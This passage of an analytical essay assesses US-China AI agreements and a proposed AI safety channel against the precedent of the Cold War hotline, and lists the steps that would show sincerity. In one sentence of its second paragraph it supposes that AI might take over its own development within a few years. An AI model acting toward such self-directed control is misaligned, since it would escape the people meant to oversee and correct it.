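People who see the American and Chinese agreements as a beginning can point to the Cold War hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, when no treaty limited their nuclear weapons. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain the movements of their fleets. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

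The hotline is a modest precedent, because the first limits on missile launchers came nine years later and the Soviet arsenal grew throughout that time. A similar delay would put the first limits on AI in 2035. That might be soon enough if Ding is right that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power over decades, but it would be far too late if AI takes over its own development in the next few years.

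The other interpretation is that the agreements let both governments look responsible while they compete as before. Both could have signed everything that Trump and Xi have announced on AI without intending to slow down. The norms mostly repeat existing policy, the American president opposes strong rules, and the United States tightened its chip limits in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

Both readings can be partly right, because the steps have different purposes. A warning channel is meant to keep an accident from turning into a war, and it can do that even between countries racing as hard as they can. So far the agreements are better evidence that both governments fear a misunderstanding than that either is willing to hold back.

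Governments would hold summits and issue statements whether or not they were sincere, so more of these won't settle the matter. Steps that require some sacrifice would be more informative. The easiest would be to write down what counts as an incident and name the offices that will answer calls. The US-Soviet hotline began operating ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. Almost eight weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, the public still didn't know who would run the AI channel. China could also publish the promise on military decisions that Bessent says Xi has made.

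A stronger sign would be a government reporting an embarrassing incident that its rival might never have discovered. An even stronger sign would be a government changing its plans for a system it already wanted, such as by redesigning a weapon to keep a person in control or holding back a model until both countries had seen its test results.

The channel would also have to stay open during a serious dispute. China broke off military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xi's decision to meet Trump three days after the new chip limits suggests that he now values continued talks more, but maintaining them would be much harder in a crisis over Taiwan than in a dispute over chips.
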